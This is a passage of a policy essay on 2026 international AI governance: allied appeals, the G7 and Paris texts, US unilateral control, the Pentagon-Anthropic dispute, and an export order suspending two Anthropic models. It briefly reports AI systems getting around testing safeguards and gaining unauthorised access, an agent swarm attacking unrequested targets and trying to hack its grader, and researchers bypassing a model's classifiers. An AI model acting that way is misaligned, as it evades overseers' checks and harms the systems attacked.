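
The published reports on the second and third exercises list nine participants, and the United States is not one of them. It still does joint testing, as CAISI did with its British counterpart on Kimi K3, but seems to prefer working with one close partner. The network's members have made some progress toward shared test methods by running the same tests and comparing the results, mostly on models that anyone can download. But no member has promised to use a shared method when it assesses an unreleased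 American model, which is the case that common rules would have to cover.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call for control

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short appeal for more control over the most advanced AI models. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 names at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Twelve of the 20 countries are treaty allies of the United States, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye. The other eight include Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

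The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal by the day after its launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk (2026, *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*). Stanford HAI credits six countries with a notable model in 2025, and only Canada among them endorsed the appeal at its launch. Most of the first signatories were asking for duties that would fall on other countries' companies.

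The leaders' strongest demand is for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. However, they addressed this demand to companies and did not promise to pass laws requiring such tests. EU members already have a law that requires developers to evaluate the largest models, but Canada, whose prime minister also signed, relies on a voluntary code.

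Governments are to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The most ambitious proposal is only that UN members "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The appeal does not deal with governments that cut off foreign users, although the American order against Anthropic was only three months old. The leaders asked for access to evaluation in every region, but not for access to the models or for notice before a supplier country withdraws that access. They may have left this out so that Washington would be more likely to join, but it did not.

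*Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reports blunt criticism of the text in Norway. The law professor Malcolm Langford pointed out that it has no treaty, obligation or possible sanctions behind it, and called it a promise to want to make rules rather than the rules themselves. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, added that a signature from Støre does not control what an American company develops, and wished that Europe would put more effort into innovation. Støre accepts that international control can succeed only if the United States and China take part.

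Langford is right about the law, but the appeal had some influence on the agenda. Seven weeks later, governments and companies cited it in the Paris Call and addressed two of its demands in more detail, independent evaluation and the sharing of incident reports.

### The G7 ministers' statement of 20 October

The G7 is a better test of what the United States will accept, because the United States is a member. France, which held the presidency in 2026, convened the group's digital and technology ministers online on 20 October to follow up on their meeting in May and the leaders' summit at Evian in June. The American government took part. The ministers discussed loss of control, hacking, and the use of models to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons, as well as measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release.

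France published the outcome as a chair's statement, which is the host's report on a discussion and needs no signatures. Its strongest passage is about sharing information. According to Akinai, G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks and incidents that frontier models cause. The statement sets no deadline for this and does not define an incident. It attributes even the remark that the risks are "inherently global" to the French presidency, not to all the members.

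The ministers also considered ways to coordinate better, including a dedicated high-level group, but did not decide to create one. Better coordination is needed because the G7 already has four separate channels that might deal with a serious incident: the digital ministries' working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a foreign ministries' group. If an AI agent broke into banks in three countries, all four might have to be involved, and nobody currently has the job of bringing them together.

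For practical work, the statement points to existing bodies, including the institutes' network, the international standards organisations and the Hiroshima reporting framework, with developers cooperating voluntarily. Akinai thinks this suits Japan, because a new institution would start a contest over its design and leadership, while using existing ones keeps a Japanese initiative at the centre. It probably suits Washington too, because none of them can compel an American company to act.

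### The Paris Call of 9 November

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. Participants included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting declaration, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

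By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, bringing the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) to nine governments. Germany, Australia and the European Commission, which had backed the September appeal, were not on it. The text seems to have been written in a hurry. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it.

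The developers make the firmest promise, which is to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". OpenAI and Anthropic have thus publicly endorsed a commitment close to the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. The promise is limited to models within the developers' control, and once a company such as Mistral has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies that other people run. The developers acknowledge the risk that users will strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, but they make no specific promise about it.

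The wording on outside testing is much looser. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices and arrangements, so a company could keep this promise without changing anything it does.

Governments make fewer specific promises than the companies do. They commit to offer confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation. They also recognise that the law should settle who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage across borders. They see value in a common classification of serious incidents and in sharing information about them promptly, but they agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

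Two other passages could matter more in the long run. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. If they do, an official in Oslo could compare a French test with a British one line by line, which is one requirement of mutual recognition. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" means that a country could adopt a standard that another country wrote. However, the commitment has no effect in a country whose authorities have neither established nor recognised a standard.

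### Whether the Paris Call has any teeth

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Stanciuc similarly observes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Companies must have the promised shutdown mechanism, but governments and companies have not agreed on any test result or event that would oblige a company to use it. They have not set the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, nor did they repeat the September appeal's idea that states should meet when a model crosses one.

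In 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence organised a global call for "red lines" that no AI system should cross. In September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments in their *Statement on RSI 2026* to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. The Paris Call contains no such limit.

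Macron defended the meeting by saying it had produced commitments on the right priorities: independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. He wrote that these came "from all", but the American treasury secretary attended and his government did not sign. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety research group, supported the text, and so did AI Safety Connect, which had written the September statement with CeSIA.

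A better defence than Macron's is that some of the signatories have laws of their own, and a regulator can use a public promise as evidence of what a company considers feasible. If OpenAI has committed to a shutdown mechanism in Paris, it will find it harder to tell the European Commission, or a future Congress, that such a mechanism is impractical. But this defence depends on binding law elsewhere, so CeSIA's point about the declaration itself largely stands. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China.

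### What changes when the United States takes part

The table lists the most demanding element of each text and the American position on it. "Degree" refers to the five degrees of coordination, from shared principles to a joint body.

| Text | United States | Most demanding element | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Joint research on frontier risks | Shared principles |
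| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Proposals for shared risk thresholds | Shared principles |
| Institutes' joint tests, 2024–25 | Helped lead the first of three | The same tests, with results compared | Shared test methods, in part |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Broad aims for open and safe AI | Shared principles |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | G7 member | Companies answer the same questions in public | Shared principles, with a common form |
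| Call for Control, September 2026 | Absent | Mandatory testing before release | Shared principles |
| G7 chair's statement, October 2026 | Attended | Coordinated sharing of incident information | Shared principles |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Attended, did not sign | Shutdown mechanisms; test findings in a standard format | Shared principles, with a plan for shared test methods |

In the autumn of 2026 there was a fairly clear pattern in which groups that included the United States as a member only described their discussions, while the other countries wrote of mandatory testing, strict compliance and shutdown when it stayed out or declined to sign. There are only a handful of cases, though, and February 2025 does not fit the pattern, since the United States refused a text that would have required almost nothing of it. The current administration may object less to particular duties than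 to other countries helping to decide them.

Many of the countries that used the stronger wording also had little to lose by it. A government with no frontier developer gives up nothing when it calls for mandatory testing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would accept for an industry of its own. France, Britain and Japan, which have AI companies to protect, signed the softer Paris text but did not join the launch of the September appeal. Britain also had its own plans for the G20, so it may have had other reasons for its choice.

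OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft went further than the American government by signing the declaration in Paris. It probably requires little of them beyond what they already do, and it gives them some influence over the standards that may follow. Their participation also lets allies get some cooperation directly from the developers, unless Washington forbids it.

Cooperation on testing is moving fastest between small groups of countries. Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and Britain signed a letter of intent. Under it, AI Norway, a hub within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, will seek to work more closely with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models and assessing their risks. The letter is not binding either, but the two governments intend to follow it with a detailed memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Norway would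 gain access to expertise that would take it years to build alone.

The allies share many principles and the beginnings of common test methods, but none of these texts establishes mutual recognition, matching legal duties or a joint body. American reluctance explains only part of this. Any of the countries that called for mandatory testing in September could pass its own law requiring it for models sold on its territory, but none promised in the appeal to do so.

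## Why a leading country is drawn to control AI alone

A country that makes nearly all the frontier models has a serious argument for controlling them alone, and most governments in that position would probably find it tempting. This argument, along with a dislike of foreign regulators, makes the United States reluctant to share decisions. The argument rests on four premises.

1. Frontier models have military and cyber value.
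2. The leading country can deny them to others.
3. Consulting allies takes time and risks leaks.
4. Shared rules would bind the leader more than anyone else.

If all four premises are true, the leader seems to do better by deciding alone who may use its models. But the last two premises concern different decisions. The third, about delay and leaks, matters in an emergency, when officials have days to decide whether to suspend a model, while the fourth, about the uneven burden of shared rules, matters for permanent law. A government could accept the third premise and still join a system of common rules if it kept the right to act first in an emergency.

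### Military value and the power to withhold it

The Pentagon's purchases are good evidence for the first premise. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The models' skill at hacking adds to their military value.

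None of this shows that the country with the better model wins a war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, and why the discussion leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Nobody has given a convincing answer. However, the premise only requires the models to be useful enough to keep from a rival. An intelligence agency would want to keep a hacking tool to itself even if the tool worked for only a few months before defenders caught up.

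In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (their "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (their "chokepoint effect").

One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, a messaging system in Belgium that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, following pressure from Washington and a decision by the EU, and Iran then found it much harder to get paid for its oil. Farrell and Newman add that a state with a hub on its territory still needs laws and agencies that can compel the companies that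 run the hub.

The United States can obtain information about foreign users of frontier AI and cut off their access. Foreign users mostly reach frontier models through servers that American companies control. Those servers receive every request, so an American court could order a company to hand over whatever records it keeps of a foreign ministry's questions. The Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

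But a model is a weaker hub than SWIFT. A bank that loses SWIFT loses its link to thousands of other banks, while an office that replaces Claude with Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model that is only a few months behind. Chips are more like SWIFT, because one manufacturer makes almost all the leading ones.

The power to deny other countries access to models is therefore real but short-lived, and using it would hurt allies more than rivals. China has its own models and would lose little if Washington blocked foreign access to Claude, whereas allies have built services that depend on American models.

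A customer can also avoid depending on the hub by running the model on its own systems, as the Pentagon does. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, and has no technical way to enforce its contract terms there. An allied government with the same arrangement would have much less to fear from a sudden order, at least until it needed a newer model.

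### Delay, leaks and the burden of shared rules

The June order is the best evidence that consulting allies takes time. By Rasser's account, it came at the end of a 24-hour scramble. The allies could not have agreed on anything that quickly, because they had no procedure for it. While governments talk, anyone who has found a way around a model's safeguards can use it, and each official who is briefed is another person who might reveal the method.

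The US government has kept even its general procedure for reviewing AI models secret. On 9 September 2026, a coalition of advocates urged President Trump to publish the voluntary review framework behind his June executive order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Since the administration has not shown the framework to Americans, it is unlikely to discuss an urgent flaw with thirty foreign governments.

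However, much of the delay comes from the lack of a procedure, which governments could create. British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3 soon after its release. This was easy because anyone could download the model, but the two countries have exchanged far more sensitive intelligence for eighty years. The third premise is a strong argument against consulting every ally, but a fairly weak one against consulting two or three.

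The fourth premise is right about the burdens of common rules. If the allies all required independent testing before release, American developers would do most of the testing and face most of the delay. Canada and France would each regulate only one or two companies of their own but gain a say over a dozen foreign models.

The leading country also has two reasons to join a common system. First, American companies already have to meet EU law if they want to sell in Europe, so staying out would not free them from foreign rules and would leave Washington with less influence over what those rules require. Second, the leader would probably write much of any shared text. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objecting to a plan under which "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would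 agree on standards and speed limits. A small developer in Toronto would find it harder than OpenAI to pay for a demanding test. Common rules could therefore protect the leader's position, which is why some of its rivals distrust them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Domestic politics also pushes a leading country toward controlling AI alone. Some government agencies want to use models without conditions set by anyone else, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows how far it would go to get this.

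In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

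Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the undisputed account in the court record, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon would never give its other suppliers a veto. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or subversion, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

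Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Two courts then reached opposite results. They were reviewing separate designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The California case concerned a defence procurement statute and Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. The case in the federal appeals court in Washington concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

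In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had first relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its models, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

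The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority saw a dispute over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not retaliation for Anthropic's views on regulation. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way abroad. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it was for the president and the secretary "to balance the competing risks". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

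The Pentagon responded excessively to a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals judges worried in particular about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Allied governments have the same worry about American models, except that Washington is the party able to turn them off.

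The Pentagon would not accept two restrictions from an American company, so it is unlikely to accept any from a group of foreign governments. Common rules could avoid this conflict by exempting military use, as the EU's AI Act does. The Pentagon might still object to a foreign institute testing a model before release, because the results could reveal what the Pentagon's own version can do.

### Foreign regulators and the race with China

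American officials have been openly hostile to international rules. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation promoted American technology as a way for allies to gain control of their own AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Four months later, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two American models. It is hard to believe that American technology gives allies control of their own AI if the US government can withdraw it without notice.

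Fear of China is a more respectable and probably stronger motive. On 13 September, Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Safety advocates share part of this worry. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but warned that a slowdown by one party could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, 2026).

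This is a good argument against one country slowing down a lot, but a much weaker one against common rules in general, since few of the duties under discussion would slow research. A company can train its next model while examiners test the current one, and reporting an incident to six allied governments takes hardly more time than reporting it to one. The argument applies fully only to rules that limit the pace of development. The heads of the largest American developers endorsed such rules in September.

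### What the AI companies committed to in September 2026

The idea of pacing had already spread among the companies' staff. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The statement did not commit anyone to using those tools. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

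Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

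Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). However, they were endorsing its general direction, and Hassabis said the details still needed work. Amodei's plan has three steps, and in September the companies made a firm promise only on the first.

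| Step | What the companies promised | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access | Anthropic committed at once; OpenAI said it would follow | Nothing, in Anthropic's case |
| Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | General support, no agreed limit | Other developers joining; government support, including on competition law |
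| Democratic governments seek limits with China and other authoritarian states | Nothing; this is for governments | A way to verify compliance |

The evaluators would have badges, company laptops and access to both the training process and finished models. They would check whether a company keeps its promises. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had slowed down, but this first step would not slow development by itself.

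The second step depends on competition law because American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Altman was less insistent on this point. Huamani and Chan report that he welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

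The most important condition concerns China. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of their authoritarian rivals, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Published estimates put the lead of American models at about three to eight months, depending on the model and the skill. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, which would require China to slow down too or the American lead to grow.

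They may be a little closer than they look. American companies have stronger models than they release, so the true lead could be longer, and Chinese developers who learn from the outputs of American models would slow somewhat if those models improved more slowly. Neither effect seems large enough to turn a few months into two years. The second step alone would cause a short delay, and a longer one depends on the third step.

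Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still, and an agreement to hold back AI development as a whole would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

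Critics doubted the motives and the method. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race would probably lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the essay would look like a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Sacks's test is fair for the evaluators, and the two leading companies accepted it there, but it is less fair for a speed limit, since a company that slows alone may lose its customers to one that does not.

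The White House responded on 29 September with an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The administration thus adopted the part of the plan that needs no foreign cooperation and left out the slowdown.

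By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on self-improving AI, and describes first voluntary steps toward following it. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He has argued most prominently for slowing down, yet he shares the main premise of those who refuse to, and disagrees with them chiefly about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

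### What acting alone costs

Lost revenue is the most direct cost. After the June order, Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning the two models off for everyone, so it temporarily lost American customers as well as foreign ones. A restriction of a few weeks may cost a large developer little in immediate sales, but the loss is greater later if foreign banks and ministries decide they cannot build anything important on a service that might be shut off. Developers that spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing need those customers.

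Allies will also look for substitutes, and each one they adopt weakens the next threat to cut them off. An ally needs a model that is good enough and that nobody can switch off, even if it is weaker than Claude. Open-weight models can't be switched off once downloaded, and the best ones are Chinese. A cut-off meant to protect the American lead could therefore give Chinese developers new users.

A third drawback of controlling AI alone is that it could weaken controls on advanced chips. The United States cannot keep these chips from China by itself, because smugglers route shipments through other countries and allies supply some of the machines that make the chips. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of such machines in 2023 after talks with Washington. Smugglers have already brought in a large share of China's AI chips, so more enforcement is needed, but an ally that has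 just lost access to American models has less reason to assign more customs officers to the job.

This last drawback is the most speculative of the three. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own reasons for keeping advanced technology from the Chinese military, and they might keep their controls whatever Washington did. But the chip controls help to preserve the American lead, and by Amodei's reasoning any slowdown depends on that lead. Even a small loss of Dutch or Japanese cooperation on the controls would therefore do serious harm.

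### Consult or act alone: a worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how these costs compare in an emergency. The figures are invented. Suppose someone finds a way around the safeguards of an American model, and the government must choose between suspending foreign access at once and first agreeing on a response with its allies. Acting alone is the better choice if

weekly risk × weeks of delay × harm > lost revenue and trust.

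Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that someone uses the flaw to cause a disaster, and that the disaster would do $100 billion in harm. Each week of talks then has an expected cost of $1 billion. If acting alone costs $2 billion in lost revenue and trust, it costs the same as holding talks for two weeks.

| Procedure | Delay | Expected cost of consulting | Cost of acting alone | Better choice |
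|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation arranged from scratch | 4 weeks | $4 billion | $2 billion | Act alone |
| Standing allied procedure | 1 week | $1 billion | $2 billion | Consult |
| Standing procedure, with an added 1% chance of a damaging leak | 1 week | $2 billion | $2 billion | Equal |

The danger is the same in the first two rows, so a government that acts alone in one and consults in the other may not have changed its view of AI or of its allies. To consult, it only needs named contacts, an agreed test and a deadline. The procedure should involve few people because even a small chance of a leak can cancel the benefit of speed, as the last row shows.

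The calculation can overstate the benefit of consultation because it assumes that consultation avoids the whole $2 billion cost. If the allies agree that the model must go offline, the developer still loses the revenue, and consultation preserves only the trust. If trust accounts for half of the $2 billion, a one-week consultation procedure only breaks even.

It also leaves out what the allies might contribute. Their experts could discover that the alarm is false, or that repairing the safeguards would be enough, which would spare the leader a needless shutdown. A third option is missing too, in which the leader suspends the model for a few days and consults the allies meanwhile. In many real cases, that would probably work better than either choice alone, as long as the suspension ended automatically unless the allies agreed to extend it.

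The loss of trust also varies from one cut-off to the next. Customers may take the first for an accident, but a third would persuade most of them to leave, so a government that weighs each case separately will act alone too often. The 1% weekly chance of a disaster from a newly found flaw is also a guess, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. At a quarter of that risk, even four weeks of talks would do less expected harm than acting alone.

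Finally, the officials who decide do not bear the losses in the formula. The developer loses the revenue, and later governments have to deal with the distrust. If officials wait and an attack follows, they will take the blame, whereas few people will ever know whether a shutdown was necessary. They therefore have reason to act alone even when the formula favours consultation.

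## The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign access

On 12 June 2026 American officials made an emergency decision to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, apparently without consulting any ally. Within hours the company turned both models off for everyone in the world. Ten days earlier, it had offered a closely related model to power companies, hospitals and software makers in more than fifteen countries.

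### Ten days from wider access to shutdown

In April, Anthropic gave the related model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to about fifty organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

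TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen of the countries. Most are US treaty allies, such as Germany, Japan and Canada, but the list also includes India and Switzerland. The EU's cybersecurity agency was about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). British banks were still waiting for access, which the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, blamed on political delays in the United States, according to Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access*.

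On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few of its partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

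Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way past some of them. Rasser recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. That meant anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any company incorporated elsewhere. The requirement treated a hospital in Toronto the same as an intelligence service in Moscow. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

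### What changed the government's mind

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners that regained access were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

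Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic reported that day that it had also restored Mythos 5. But according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still coordinating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for its wider group of partners, including foreign ones. The law no longer required a licence, but the government seems to have kept some influence over which allied institutions got the model.

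The official reason for the reversal was a new assessment of what Lutnick called "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. Anthropic adds that it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It says it also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for their tests.

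The new classifier alone is a weak explanation for why the government gave way. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, the government's institute, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier removed only a small danger, and the promises probably mattered a good deal. The government also had a practical reason to change course. A week into the shutdown, Shamir (2026) predicted in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the controls would not last, because they barred foreign employees who were crucial to building Anthropic's next models.

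The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending software.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied but publicly objected that the process kept the best tools from "global partners who need them", as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports.

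| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Licence requirement under export law | Request from the White House |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Wide public access | Fable 5 from 1 July | From 9 July |
| Official tester | CAISI | CAISI |

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed after the extra tests. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and citing the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Formally, then, OpenAI could have ignored the request. But the government had just taken the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market, so the request was probably less voluntary than the official suggested.

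### Whether a prompt is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the export of goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. The department can tell a single company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

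If Anthropic sent a copy of a model's weights to a server in Paris, that would be an ordinary export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a French engineer who works with the weights in San Francisco probably receives such a release. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff.

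An ordinary user is a much harder case. When someone in Paris types a question, a server runs the model and sends back an answer, but the user never sees the weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access alone is not enough. According to Mayer Brown, the department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred.

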